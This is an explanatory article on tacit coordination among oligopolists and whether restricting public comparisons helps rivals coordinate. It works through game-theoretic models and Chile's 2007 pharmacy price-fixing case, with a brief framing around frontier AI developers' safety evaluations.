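# Restrictions on comparing frontier AI safety evaluations and tacit coordination among developers

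## What is tacit coordination, and what makes it possible?

Rival firms can sometimes keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Economists call this tacit coordination, and they have studied whether limits on comparative advertising make it easier. Similarly, if the companies that train the most capable AI systems could not publicly compare their safety test results, they might find it easier to settle on a common level of safety effort, which could be lower or higher than the level rivalry would produce.

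Frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Safety evaluations measure whether a model has dangerous capabilities (helping someone break into a computer network, say), whether its safeguards withstand attempts to misuse it, and whether it tends to misbehave on its own. Developers run many of these tests themselves and publish the results with each new model in a report called a system card. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent groups such as METR run others. The theory of coordination, however, comes from the study of markets where firms compete on price.

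### Agreement, coordination and soft competition

In tacit coordination, firms keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Each firm holds its price up because of how it expects its rivals to respond if it doesn't. The most direct way to keep prices high is for firms to talk to one another and agree on what to charge. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) calls such agreements cartels when they are public and explicit collusion when they are secret.

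Prices can also be above the competitive level without coordination. Where there are few sellers, a fairly high price may be each firm's most profitable choice given what the others charge. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, call this individual rivalry. One way to distinguish it from tacit coordination is to ask what a firm would do if it knew its rivals would never react. Under individual rivalry it would keep its price the same, while a coordinating firm would cut its price, because the cut would increase its immediate profit and only the expected reaction from rivals deters it.

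Most economists call this "tacit collusion". Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that "tacit coordination" might be a better term for lawyers, since the firms need not communicate. According to the OECD background paper *Unilateral Disclosure of Information with Anticompetitive Effects (e.g. through Press Announcements)* (2012), authorities almost universally condemn explicit price-fixing but generally do not treat pure interdependence among a few sellers as a violation, even though both can lead to the same prices.

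*Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) studied European Commission merger cases and found that the Commission seemed to treat tacit coordination as rare and largely confined to markets with two firms of similar size. This is evidence of what a regulator believed, which is weaker than evidence about the markets themselves.

### Salop's two-firm example

Coordination can fail even when all the firms stand to gain from it. *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination* (Salop, 1982), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, divides successful coordination into three tasks. The firms have to reach an understanding about a common course of action, move to it from their current positions, and keep to it while conditions change and each firm has private reasons to break away.

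Reaching an understanding is hard because the firms' interests differ. A price that suits one may reduce another's sales, and if they also compete on design, delivery or service, they have more to agree on. Since the law forbids them to negotiate openly, they must rely on hints in newspaper interviews and at trade association meetings.

Salop illustrates the other two tasks with a pair of firms named after Ethyl and DuPont, the main defendants in a Commission case about lead additives for petrol. In each period each firm picks a high price or a low one. The profits are made up for illustration:

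| | DuPont prices high | DuPont prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethyl prices high** | 100 each | Ethyl −10, DuPont 140 |
| **Ethyl prices low** | Ethyl 140, DuPont −10 | 70 each |

Whatever DuPont does, Ethyl earns more in that period by pricing low. It earns 140 instead of 100 if DuPont prices high, and 70 instead of −10 if DuPont prices low. The same is true for DuPont. If they set prices only once, both would price low and earn 70 each, though both would prefer the 100 each would earn if both priced high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

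Now suppose both firms start at the low price. If Ethyl raises its price first, its profit drops from 70 to −10 until DuPont follows. DuPont earns 140 in the meantime, so it has good reason to delay. Ethyl may foresee this and never raise its price. The problem also recurs, because the best joint price changes whenever costs and demand do, and the firms then have to move to a new price.

### The patience threshold

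Once both firms charge the high price, what can keep them there is the future. Suppose that if either undercuts, both will price low in every later period. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning the value today of one dollar of profit next period. A firm that keeps to the high price collects 100 every period, which is worth 100/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that undercuts collects 140 once and 70 in every period afterwards, which is worth 140 + 70δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sums by (1 − δ), keeping to the high price is at least as good when

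100 ≥ 140(1 − δ) + 70δ,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (140 − 100) / (140 − 70) = 40/70 ≈ 0.57.

This number is the patience threshold. In Overgaard and Møllgaard's general formula, it equals the temptation to cheat (here 40, the one-period gain from undercutting) divided by the sum of that temptation and the reward for adherence (here 30, the gap between 100 and 70). A firm that values next period's dollar at more than 57 cents today does better by keeping its price high, and a less patient firm does better by taking the 140. A lower threshold makes coordination easier because less patient firms can sustain it. The −10 is not in the formula because, although it affects whether firms reach the high price, a firm deciding whether to cheat does not bear that loss.

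Almost any solvent company would meet the threshold of 0.57, which corresponds to an interest rate of 75 percent if a period lasts a year and only interest matters. Taken at face value, the example suggests that pairs of rivals should be able to coordinate nearly everywhere.

It leaves out several factors that make coordination harder. One is the number of firms. For identical products, Ivaldi and colleagues put the threshold at 0.50 with two sellers and 0.67 with three, because each of three sellers has a smaller share of the joint profit to protect and more customers to take from rivals. They also point to new entrants: if entry is going to erode profits anyway, a firm has less to lose from retaliation. Punishment may also be temporary. Salop credits the legal scholar Richard Posner with observing that firms have less to fear from starting a price war if they can easily restore the high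 price afterward.

The threshold also shows only that a high price *can* last. If firms are patient enough, many other patterns can last too, including no coordination at all, and the theory does not determine which one occurs. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models firms that all expect rivals to at least match any price increase but do not know who should lead, or to what price. In this model, the price settles below the best one the firms could have sustained, so the lack of express communication limits their gains.

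### Secret cheating and noisy signals

The example so far assumes that DuPont notices Ethyl's price cut after one period. If the cut goes unnoticed for k periods, Ethyl earns 140 for k periods before dropping to 70, and the threshold becomes 0.57 to the power 1/k. The threshold is 0.76 for a lag of two periods, 0.87 for four and 0.95 for twelve. Overgaard and Møllgaard note that large, infrequent orders have a similar effect, because it takes longer for the next chance to retaliate to arrive. Unreliable detection also raises the threshold. By their formula, the threshold in the example is 0.73 if DuPont has a 50% chance of spotting a cut, and 0.93 if it has a 10% chance.

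Secrecy is the centre of Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*. George Stigler, a Chicago economist who later won the Nobel prize, took it for granted that firms wish to collude and asked why they so often fail. His answer was policing. Any firm that can secretly break the arrangement gains by doing so, and the others often cannot see what individual customers pay. Asking the customers is not much help. A buyer who reveals a discount and then loses it learns to keep quiet, and some buyers invent offers to test the sellers. (Governments are an exception. They open sealed bids in public, which is why Stigler expected collusion to work best against them.)

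A firm has to infer cheating from the customers it loses, and customers leave for many reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to suspecting that a die is loaded. A player who loses 20 rounds of 50, when 15 losses would be expected by chance, may just be unlucky, but losing at the same rate over 1,000 rounds is good reason to quit. Stigler calculated how much business a cheating firm could take before a rival would infer the cheating. With two sellers and customers who return 95 percent of the time, it could take about 7 percent of average sales in a market of 20 buyers, but only 1.5 percent in a market of 400.

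The number of customers also affects how easily rivals learn of discounts. If rivals have a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one discount, they have a 63 percent chance of hearing about at least one when 100 customers receive discounts, and are practically certain to when 1,000 do. Stigler remarks that nobody has yet found a way to advertise a price cut to many customers while keeping it from every rival. This matters for any rule about public comparison, because an open announcement increases both what customers can see and compare (customer-side transparency) and what sellers can see of each other (rival-side transparency).

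Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled coordination when evidence of cheating is always ambiguous. In their model, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which falls if someone overproduces or if demand is weak. The firms hold output down as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it drops below that level, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then resume restricting output.

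In this model, price wars break out even though no firm ever cheats and every firm knows this. If firms forgave a low price because weak demand was to blame, any of them could overproduce without being punished, and the arrangement would collapse. Random changes in demand therefore cost the firms money even when coordination works. In one illustration, with figures close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, a ten-week price war occurs about once a year, so the firms spend roughly a fifth of their time competing. The railroads had a cartel, though, and Green and Porter think it natural to assume an explicit agreement behind a scheme this elaborate, while allowing that a tacit one is logically possible.

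In *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, Rojas ran laboratory experiments that included Green and Porter's assumptions and found that knowledge of rivals' actions was a key factor in collusion.

### Facilitating practices

Firms that cannot coordinate under existing conditions may be able to change those conditions through a facilitating practice, a business practice or rule that makes coordination easier to reach or maintain. Salop adds that the economic analysis is the same whether firms adopted the practice for that purpose or came upon it by accident. He distinguishes two ways such practices work.

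Sellers can exchange information by verifying each other's price quotes or giving advance notice of price changes. This shortens both the time a cheat earns the 140 and the time a price leader bears the −10. Authorities still reason this way. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) assesses any disclosure by whether it helps rivals reach a common understanding, monitor each other or make punishment credible.

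Incentive management changes the profits themselves. In Salop's purest example, each firm signs a contract to pay an outside party 50 whenever it charges less than the high price and its rival has not matched the cut. Undercutting then earns a firm 90 instead of 140. Since this is less than the 100 it earns when both charge the high price, each firm's best choice is the high price as long as the other keeps to it, no matter how patient the firm is. The penalty also makes the move to the high price easier, because a firm that delays following a price increase earns 90 when it could earn 100.

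Ordinary sales contracts can have a similar effect. A most-favoured-customer clause guarantees the buyer the best price the seller offers anyone. In one version, the seller must refund earlier customers if it later lowers its price, which penalises every price cut. The US Justice Department alleged that General Electric and Westinghouse used such clauses in selling turbine generators. Cooper (1986), in *Most-Favored-Customer Pricing and Tacit Collusion*, showed that in a two-firm market at least one firm will choose to offer such a clause. A firm can gain from doing so even if its rival does not. When Salop adds a middle price to the example and lets only Ethyl offer the clause, profits can rise from 70 each to 80 for Ethyl and 130 for DuPont.

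In a meeting-competition clause, a seller promises to match a rival's lower offer. The common "meet or release" form also lets the seller release the customer instead of matching. Customers have to report the rival's offer to use the clause, so they do the monitoring and the seller learns of lower offers almost immediately. Without the release option, the seller has to match, so a rival can expect to gain no customers by undercutting. Some AI developers' safety policies contain a loosely similar adjustment clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

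Buyers accept such clauses because each gets a benefit, such as insurance against paying more than the next customer, or the freedom to buy before they have finished shopping around. But the clauses also weaken sellers' incentive to discount, which mostly harms other buyers. Salop thinks some of the benefits are real and wants authorities to judge the clauses case by case. A limit on comparative advertising would be unusual among these practices, since it withholds information from buyers and gives them no such promise in return.

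The evidence that these practices raise prices is suggestive. Holt and Scheffman (1985), in *The Effects of Advance Notice and Best-Price Policies*, describe laboratory markets in which David Grether and Charles Plott tested several of them together. Without the practices, prices stayed close to the competitive level. With all of them in place, prices rose about halfway from there to the level that theory predicts when firms compete by choosing quantities, but there were too few experiments to tell which practice caused the rise. In Holt and Scheffman's model, the clauses can hold prices above the competitive level under some conditions and have no effect under others. Even where they work, a firm gains by undercutting any price above the level predicted for quantity competition, so the clauses cannot raise prices to the monopoly level.

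## How could stopping sellers from comparing their products help them coordinate?

A comparison restriction is any law, contract, benchmark rule or industry understanding that limits public comparison of named rivals' results. It takes information away from customers and gives rivals no new information. Rivals may even lose some, since a seller that advertises its price next to a competitor's also reveals its own price to that competitor. People commonly argue that publishing fewer comparisons makes coordination easier because rivals can observe and match each other more easily, but this argument treats buyers and rivals as a single audience.

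Overgaard and Møllgaard describe a similar confusion in public policy. Antitrust officials worry about information that passes between firms, while consumer agencies want buyers to be able to shop around. Both can be right, because they are concerned with different information going to different people. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that writers on collusion rarely distinguish between kinds of transparency. It adds that transparency for consumers might make collusion harder, because a firm gains more by undercutting its rivals when consumers can find the best offer.

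In the model in *Transparency and Tacit Collusion* (Schultz, 2001), coordination became harder when buyers could see more and easier when sellers could see more. When both could see more, it became harder on balance. A restriction that left both worse informed would therefore help sellers coordinate in this model, but only because buyers could see less.

Stopping comparisons could help sellers coordinate by giving each less reason to undercut the others, since a lower price wins fewer customers when fewer buyers compare. But it also makes a price war less damaging, because sellers competing for fewer buyers earn more during one, and this weakens the threat that keeps prices high. A public restriction might also lead each seller to expect the others to compete less aggressively. Prices might also rise without coordination, if sellers have less reason to charge low prices when their customers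 don't compare.

### Two sellers with identical products

Suppose two sellers offer the same product. A share L of buyers compares prices and buys from the cheaper seller. The rest find comparing too much trouble. Half of them go to each seller, and they pay any price up to what the product is worth to them. The economist Hal Varian introduced this kind of model in 1980, and *Search and Equilibrium Prices* (Cabral, Schober and Woll, 2019) uses it to study collusion. For simplicity, suppose also that production costs nothing and that the sellers earn 100 in total when both charge the highest price buyers will pay.

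If they coordinate on that price, each earns 50. A seller that undercuts very slightly keeps its half of the buyers who don't compare, worth 50(1 − L), and wins all the buyers who do, worth 100L. Its profit for that period is 50(1 + L).

If coordination breaks down, each seller varies its price unpredictably, because the other seller could slightly undercut any fixed price. A seller can always earn 50(1 − L) by charging the full price and selling only to buyers who don't compare. Competition for the buyers who do compare prevents it from earning more on average, so its average profit under competition is 50(1 − L).

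The temptation to cheat, 50(1 + L) − 50, and the reward for adherence, 50 − 50(1 − L), both come to 50L. The patience threshold is therefore

50L / (50L + 50L) = 0.5.

L cancels out. The table compares a market where 80 percent of buyers compare prices with one where only 20 percent do.

| Each seller's profit per period | L = 0.8 | L = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinate | 50 | 50 |
| It undercuts the other | 90 | 60 |
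| Both compete | 10 | 40 |
| Temptation to cheat | 40 | 10 |
| Reward for adherence | 40 | 10 |
| Patience threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A restriction that reduced L from 0.8 to 0.2 would cut both the temptation to cheat and the reward for adherence by three quarters, so sellers would need exactly as much patience to coordinate as before. Buyers would still be worse off if the sellers were competing, since their total spending would rise from 20 to 80. If the sellers were already coordinating, buyers would pay 100 either way. With n sellers, the patience threshold is 1 − 1/n, which also does not depend on L.

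Even patient sellers may not find coordination worthwhile. Cabral and colleagues assume that coordination has a cost, which includes the difficulty of settling on a price and the risk of an investigation. Each seller gains 50L from coordinating, which is 40 when 80 percent of buyers compare and 10 when 20 percent do. If coordination cost each seller 20 per period, sellers would coordinate in the first case and compete in the second. A restriction that reduced the share of buyers who compare from 80 to 20 percent would then end the coordination, and buyers would pay 80 instead of 100.

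This model predicts that as more buyers compare, prices first fall, because competition gets tougher, and then rise, because coordination becomes more attractive. Cabral and colleagues found this pattern in diesel prices at 86 filling stations in Dortmund in May 2015. Across the stations, the average price varied by about 2.5 cents a litre with the extent of comparison shopping. They could not observe comparison shopping directly, so they estimated it from the share of nearby residents aged 18 to 29, who use price-comparison apps more than older drivers do. That share ranged only from 11 to 16 percent. The finding is some evidence for the prediction, but it is not conclusive because it comes from one city and such a narrow range.

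### Products that differ

The two effects cancel exactly only because the products are identical. *Transparency and Tacit Collusion in a Differentiated Market* (Schultz, 2002) uses a Hotelling model, in which two sellers are at opposite ends of a line and buyers are spread out between them. A buyer's distance from a seller represents how poorly that seller's product suits them. In this model, customer-side transparency makes coordination harder, so a restriction would make it easier. The effect disappears as the products become identical, which agrees with the example above.

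To see where the difference comes from, consider a simple version in which every buyer wants one unit, coordinating sellers charge 100, and a buyer at one end of the line would need a discount of 32 to accept the product from the other end. Buyers who compare weigh price against fit, while the others assume that both prices are the same and choose the product that suits them better. The competitive price is then 32/L, where L is the share of buyers who compare, so it is 40 when 80 percent of buyers compare and 80 when 40 percent do.

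| Each seller's profit per period | L = 0.8 | L = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinate | 50 | 50 |
| It undercuts the other | 61.25 | 50.63 |
| Both compete | 20 | 40 |
| Patience threshold | 0.27 | 0.06 |

The reward for adherence falls from 30 to 10, but the temptation to cheat falls proportionally more, from 11.25 to 0.63. To win a buyer who prefers the rival's product, a seller has to offer a meaningful discount, and it has to give the same discount to customers it would have kept anyway. This is hardly worth doing when few buyers compare. If the products are identical, the smallest discount wins every buyer who compares, so the temptation shrinks only in proportion to the number of buyers who compare.

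In this example, too, a restriction raises prices even without coordination, because the competitive price doubles. If fewer than 32 percent of buyers compared, competing sellers would already charge the full 100 and would gain nothing by coordinating.

*Customer-side transparency, elastic demand, and tacit collusion under differentiation* (Rasch and Herre, 2013) reached the opposite conclusion for products that differ strongly. Demand in its model is elastic, meaning each customer buys less when the price is higher or the product suits them less well. More transparency then makes coordination easier, so a restriction on comparisons makes it harder.

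Rasch's doctoral dissertation, which sets out the model in full, explains why coordination becomes easier when more buyers compare very different products. Sellers of such products mostly care about how much their own nearby customers buy. They hardly compete for the buyers in the middle, so a seller that undercuts the others has little to fear from the competition that follows. When more buyers compare, that competition becomes tougher, and the stronger deterrent outweighs the larger gain from undercutting. For fairly similar products, the relationship is U-shaped. Starting from a market where few buyers are informed, more transparency first makes coordination easier and later makes it harder.

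This result does not matter much in practice, because strongly differentiated sellers have little to gain from coordinating. In one case from the upper half of the range of differentiation that Rasch considers, the formulas imply that when every buyer is informed, competing sellers charge about 7 percent less than coordinating ones but earn only about half a percent less. In the same case, the patience threshold is 0.48 when every buyer is informed and 0.49 when half are, so a restriction makes coordination only slightly harder.

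Both models are about buyers' knowledge of prices. Rasch also describes an earlier model by Møllgaard and Overgaard in which transparency means how well buyers can compare the characteristics or quality of products. The products are the same, but buyers who compare poorly think they differ. With two firms, an intermediate level of transparency makes coordination hardest, while with five or more firms, full transparency does. The result for two firms assumes that they punish cheating by going back to ordinary competition. If they use the harshest credible punishment instead, full transparency makes coordination hardest for them too.

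### Buyers who can search at a cost

The examples so far assume that some buyers never compare offers. In the models in *Collusion with costly consumer search* (Petrikaite, 2016), some buyers see every price for free, and the rest can look at another seller's offer at a cost. The number of fully informed buyers and the search cost for the rest can therefore be studied separately, and a restriction might change either one.

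Higher search costs for buyers make it harder for sellers of an identical product to coordinate. When the sellers coordinate, they all charge the same price, so buyers expect to gain nothing by searching. A seller that secretly undercuts the others therefore attracts only the buyers who already see every price, however high the search cost is for the rest. Once coordination breaks down, prices vary, and the search cost limits how much sellers can charge before buyers go elsewhere. A higher search cost lets them charge more at that point, which makes the punishment for cheating milder without reducing the temptation to cheat. *Transparency and Competition* (Nilsson, 1999) likewise found that lower search costs reduced prices in a single round of competition but could make coordination easier over repeated rounds, even though the sellers' own information had not changed.

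Petrikaite found that higher search costs make coordination easier when products are differentiated. This is probably because buyers search for a product that suits them even when they expect prices to be equal, and some discover a price cut as they search. When search costs are higher, fewer buyers discover the cut, so a seller gains less from undercutting.

The share of fully informed buyers has a less regular effect. De Tullio and Puleio (2021), in *Sustainability of collusion and market transparency in a sequential search market*, extended Petrikaite's result for identical products from two sellers to any number. For two sellers, their formula for the patience threshold is

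δ* = L / (1 + L − (1 − L)p*/v),

where v is the most that buyers will pay and p* is the highest price at which a buyer who is not fully informed will stop searching and buy. If p* equals v, the formula gives the familiar 0.5. As L rises, p* falls, because the buyers who search can expect to find better offers.

Suppose it costs a buyer one fifth of v to look at another price. The threshold is 0.5 when 20 percent of buyers are fully informed, about 0.37 when 35 percent are, and 0.46 when 80 percent are. When the informed share is low, raising it mainly makes price wars harsher, which supports coordination. When the share is higher, price wars are already harsh, and raising it further mainly increases the gain from undercutting. A restriction that reduced the share from 80 to 35 percent would therefore make coordination easier, but one that reduced it to 20 percent would make coordination harder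 than with no restriction.

A real restriction could easily both remove free public comparisons and make it more expensive for buyers to compare products themselves. If the products are identical and most buyers start out well informed, these changes push the threshold in opposite directions. For example, with half of buyers fully informed, doubling the search cost from one fifth of v to two fifths raises the threshold from 0.39 to 0.47.

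Laboratory work gives some support to the view that better-informed buyers do not guarantee competition. Moellers, Stuehmeier and Wenzel concluded from an experiment that lowering search costs may not make markets with few sellers more competitive. Except for Schultz's model of both sides of the market, the models above assume that sellers see each other's prices perfectly. As Garrod and Olczak note, the effect of customer-side transparency is ambiguous even under that assumption, and imperfect information among rivals complicates it further.

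### Reaching a higher price

A restriction on comparisons might help sellers move from a low price to a high one, even where it leaves the patience threshold unchanged. This move was hard in Salop's example because neither firm wanted to raise its price first.

A seller that raises its price first loses fewer customers when fewer buyers compare products. In the example with differentiated products, suppose one seller raises its price to 100 while the other stays at the competitive price. If 80 percent of buyers compare, the first seller's profit falls from 20 to 10. If 40 percent compare, it falls only from 40 to 37.5. With fewer buyers comparing, the seller could wait much longer for its rival to follow and could test the rival's intentions more often.

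The start of a restriction could also change what sellers expect of one another. A seller that stops running advertisements against a named rival may be planning to compete less, or it may have run out of budget. If every seller stops on the same known date, each has the same reason to expect the others to be less aggressive and can assume that the others have noticed too. A ban on comparative advertising among Chile's pharmacy chains may have worked this way. However, sellers would still have to work out what price to charge and who should raise theirs first, the same problems that limited the firms in Harrington's model. A shared date would probably help them most where they already had an obvious price to return to, such as the one they charged before a price war.

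This argument is harder to test than the ones about the threshold. A change in expectations cannot be observed directly, and in theory sellers could either respond to a public event or ignore it. A sudden rise in prices at the time of a restriction could result from a change in expectations, but it could also result from weaker competition because buyers can no longer compare products.

### Fixing the rules of competition

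Firms can gain from a restriction without coordinating their prices. Lande and Marvel (2000), in *The Three Types of Collusion*, proposed that American antitrust law recognise this as a separate type of collusion. In the classic type, firms jointly raise prices, restrict output or divide up the market. In the second, they act together to harm rivals outside the group. In the third, they agree on the rules of competition but still set their own prices independently.

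The most straightforward examples are limits on what consumers can find out. Car dealers in Detroit agreed to severely restrict their evening and weekend opening hours, which made it much harder for people to shop around. A society of professional engineers forbade its members to discuss price until just before signing a contract. By then the customer had usually spent a lot of time planning the project with one engineer and would have had to start again with another. Neither restriction set the prices that sellers charged.

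Once such a rule is in place, a higher price is each firm's most profitable choice. Firms don't have to watch for secret discounts or threaten a price war, so the patience threshold is irrelevant. Lande and Marvel point out that most of their cases involved products that varied from seller to seller or individually negotiated prices. Ordinary price-fixing would have been difficult in those markets. A restriction on comparison could therefore raise prices in industries that Stigler would have thought safe from collusion.

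Each firm may still be tempted to break the rule, but breaches of a rule about publicity are usually easy to spot. A dealer cannot secretly open on Sundays, and a company cannot run a comparative advertisement without its rivals finding out, though it can offer a customer a discount privately. Firms that could not police an agreement on prices may therefore be able to police one on advertising. If a law or a court imposes the restriction, the firms do not need to police it themselves.

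A price increase after a restriction doesn't by itself show that sellers are coordinating, because each may be responding on its own to customers who can no longer compare. A coordinating seller would cut its price if it knew that its rivals would never react, while a seller acting on its own would have no reason to. Nobody can observe this directly, but the pattern of prices may give a clue. In the example with identical products, competing sellers keep changing their prices and rarely charge the same amount, while coordinating sellers all charge the same steady price. The clue is weaker when products are differentiated, because competing sellers may also charge steady and similar prices.

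Lande and Marvel accept that firms sometimes have good reasons to agree on rules. Other restrictions on information also have mixed effects. *Vertical Information Restraints* (2018) examines manufacturers' rules on the lowest price retailers may advertise. These rules can help manufacturers collude, but they can also encourage retailers to provide better service, and customers and firms together may end up better or worse off.

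### When comparisons themselves soften competition

In the cases discussed so far, more comparison has always made competition tougher between sellers that are not coordinating. Barigozzi and Peitz (2004), in *Comparative Advertising and Competition Policy*, show that this effect depends on what buyers learn. They distinguish search goods, whose features buyers can check before buying, from experience goods, which buyers can judge only after using them, and credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even then.

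For search goods, comparative advertising can weaken competition. Barigozzi and Peitz imagine two products, each equally likely to be either of two types. Some buyers prefer one type and some the other, but they cannot tell which product is which, so they buy the cheaper one and the sellers compete hard on price. The products differ half the time. When they do, and truthful advertisements reveal it, buyers choose by taste and each seller can charge its own customers more, though buyers are also more likely to get a product that suits them. A restriction on comparison would lower prices but make matches worse.

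In *Transparency and prices with imperfect substitutes*, Boone and Potters (2006) found another way informed buyers can push prices up. If buyers like variety, learning about more products makes them want to buy more in total, which can raise prices when sellers cannot easily expand supply, as with ancient coins. This seems to be a narrow exception, since most sellers can produce more when demand grows.

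Barigozzi and Peitz find that comparative advertising can strengthen competition in experience and credence goods. In their basic model, a new firm competes with an established firm whose quality is known to be high. Only the two firms know whether the newcomer's product is good. Ordinary advertising does not help buyers tell, because a newcomer with a poor product would gain just as much from convincing them it was good and could buy the same advertisements.

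A newcomer's claim to match or beat a named established firm is different, because that firm has reason to sue if the claim is false. A newcomer with a poor product avoids making the claim because it risks exposure and damages, so buyers can infer that a newcomer who makes it is probably telling the truth. Buyers may also take the established firm's silence as a sign that the newcomer's product is good. If buyers cannot see what happens in court, the established firm will sue over a false claim only if the damages exceed its legal costs. If buyers learn of the verdict before buying, the threat of a lawsuit can deter false claims even with no damages.

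A restriction on comparison would take this option away from the newcomer. The established firm would keep customers who would have switched had they known that the alternative was as good, and it could charge them more. This would harm the newcomer and would not require the two firms to coordinate. The effect also depends on how accurately firms know their own quality. In a richer version of the model, an honest newcomer may be wrong about its product, and the established firm may sue over any comparison in the hope of winning damages. The newcomer may then choose ordinary advertising even when the law allows comparisons.

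## What happened to prices where comparison was restricted?

In Chile, the prices of more than 200 medicines rose sharply soon after a court stopped one pharmacy chain from comparing its prices with a rival's. In theory, such a restriction can raise prices with or without coordination. The evidence from Chile is unusually detailed because the chains ended up in court, but their coordination was explicit rather than tacit.

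### Chile's pharmacy price war

Cruz Verde, FASA and Salcobrand accounted for about 92 percent of Chile's pharmacy sales in 2007. *Equilibrium Transition and Cartel Formation* (Hao, 2026) traces the three chains' conduct using court records and daily prices for 222 medicines. In late 2006, the chains began undercutting one another on popular branded medicines. These were loss leaders, products sold cheaply, often below cost, to attract customers who will also buy other things.

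In August 2007, Cruz Verde launched a campaign that compared its prices for 685 medicines with FASA's. FASA and Salcobrand responded by cutting their prices, and many prices fell below what the chains paid for the medicines. FASA complained to the advertising industry's self-regulatory council, which ruled against the campaign in September and again in October. The council could not enforce its rulings, and selling below cost became more common while Cruz Verde appealed, according to an earlier version of Hao's study, *Equilibrium Transition from Loss-Leader Competition* (2026). On 6 November, a civil court in Santiago ordered Cruz Verde to stop the campaign, and the sustained price war ended at the same time.

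Prices did not recover immediately. Between 6 November and 8 December, the chains tried 42 times to raise the price of a medicine, and every attempt failed because at least one rival did not follow. Salcobrand, the smallest chain, made 39 of those attempts. All three chains first adopted an increase on 9 December (3 December in Hao's earlier version), after drug manufacturers had passed proposed prices and dates between the chains. Salcobrand usually raised its price first, and the other two followed within days. If one of them didn't, Salcobrand usually returned to its old price.

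The chains then repeated the procedure with other medicines. Prices had been 9–12 percent below wholesale cost. The first round of increases raised them to 22–25 percent above it, and a second round raised some to 43–48 percent above. From November 2007 to May 2008, average retail prices rose by 43 percent while wholesale costs rose by 2.2 percent. New increases slowed after the competition authority began asking the chains for information in late March, but the prices that had already gone up mostly stayed up. Alé Chilet (2017), in *Gradually Rebuilding a Relationship*, found that unit sales hardly changed. Most of the medicines needed a prescription, and the law did not let patients switch from the brand their doctor had prescribed.

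The court order made it harder for customers to compare prices, but it probably had little effect on what the chains knew about each other. They monitored prices by buying medicines in each other's shops, so they could spot price cuts without advertisements.

### Store traffic and beliefs

Hao's main explanation for the end of the price war is store traffic. A chain that sells a medicine below cost recovers the loss only if the low price brings in enough people who buy other things. Shoppers learned from the comparative advertisements which chain was cheapest. Without those advertisements, a price cut would bring in fewer people and might no longer pay for itself.

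Hao also considers the chains' expectations of each other. During the price war, a chain had little reason to expect its rivals to follow a price increase. In testimony quoted by Alé Chilet, a FASA executive recalled raising prices by 7 or 8 percent in July and August 2007, losing sales, and having to cut prices again. According to the June 2026 version of Hao's study, the court order changed these expectations because it was public and took effect on a known date. Hao's model reproduced the price rise only when it included both the change in expectations and the change in how shoppers responded to prices.

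The estimates have changed a great deal between versions. The table shows each version's estimate of price elasticity, the percentage change in a chain's sales when its price rises by 1 percent.

| Version of Hao's study | Elasticity before the ban | Elasticity after the ban | Main effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | −6.7 | −4.1 | Price cuts bring in less store traffic |
| June 2026 (median) | −1.75 | −0.6 | Shoppers respond less to price, and chains expect rivals to follow increases |
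| September 2026 (mean) | −0.35 | −0.31 | Being one of the cheaper chains attracts fewer extra customers |

The December version also reported that price increases averaged 28 percent in the first round and 24 percent in the second, for a combined increase of about 60 percent on a medicine that went through both.

The versions use different models of demand, so their elasticities are not directly comparable. Their findings about what the ban changed also differ. In the June version, the ban greatly reduced shoppers' sensitivity to price. In the September version, it barely changed this sensitivity but reduced an additional benefit of being cheap. Charging at least 5 percent less than the most expensive chain raised the odds of a purchase by 23.0 percent before the ban and by only 6.4 percent after it, on top of the ordinary effect of a lower price.

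This would have been enough to make undercutting unprofitable. In the September version, Hao calculates that a 5 percent cut in the price of the typical medicine would pay for itself in the short run only if each extra customer brought in about 12,700 pesos (roughly $25) of profit from other purchases before the ban, or 25,900 pesos after it. Hao estimates that an extra customer brought in about 16,000 pesos, so a cut would have been profitable before the ban but not after it. That estimate looks high, because it exceeds the average price of the medicines, about 12,800 pesos.

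The ban also made it slightly safer to raise prices first. According to the September estimates, a chain that restored its margin on a medicine when no other chain followed would have lost 12.2 percent of its sales within two weeks if it had done so before the ban, and 9.8 percent if it had done so afterwards. This fits the theory, but the difference is small, which may be why the attempts in November still failed.

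The ban may not have caused all of this. It affected the whole market at once, so Hao has no comparison group, and the estimates may reflect other changes in late 2007. The months after the ban also include the cartel, when the chains seldom undercut each other. For the 20 months to August 2007, Hao counted 4,947 large price cuts that made a chain the cheapest, compared with 373 for the 14 months after the ban.

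The September model also assumes that coordination through the manufacturers became available in the week of the ban, so it cannot show that the ban made that coordination possible. It no longer includes a jump in the chains' expectations when the court issued its order, so the idea that a restriction can serve as a public signal rests on the June version.

The chains' statements support the store traffic explanation. FASA's chief executive said that it "stopped making sense" for Cruz Verde to keep cutting prices that it could not advertise. But the chains were accused of price-fixing, so their executives had good reason to offer an innocent explanation for the price increases.

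### Building trust

Alé Chilet agrees that the court order took away much of the gain from selling below cost, but focuses on why the chains took four months to raise their prices. If they could have coordinated on every medicine in December, waiting cost them money. Alé Chilet argues that each chain was unsure whether the others would cooperate, so they started with medicines on which a betrayal would do the least damage and moved on to riskier ones as their confidence grew.

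Raising a medicine's price was least risky when its buyers rarely switched chains over price, because a chain that raised its price alone would lose few customers. Alé Chilet estimated how readily the buyers of each medicine switched and found that the chains raised the prices of these safer medicines first and by more. Collusion usually has the opposite effect, raising prices most where customers switch easily, because competition had kept those prices lowest. The chains monitored each other closely in the week of each increase but did so less over time, which also fits the idea that they were learning to trust each other.

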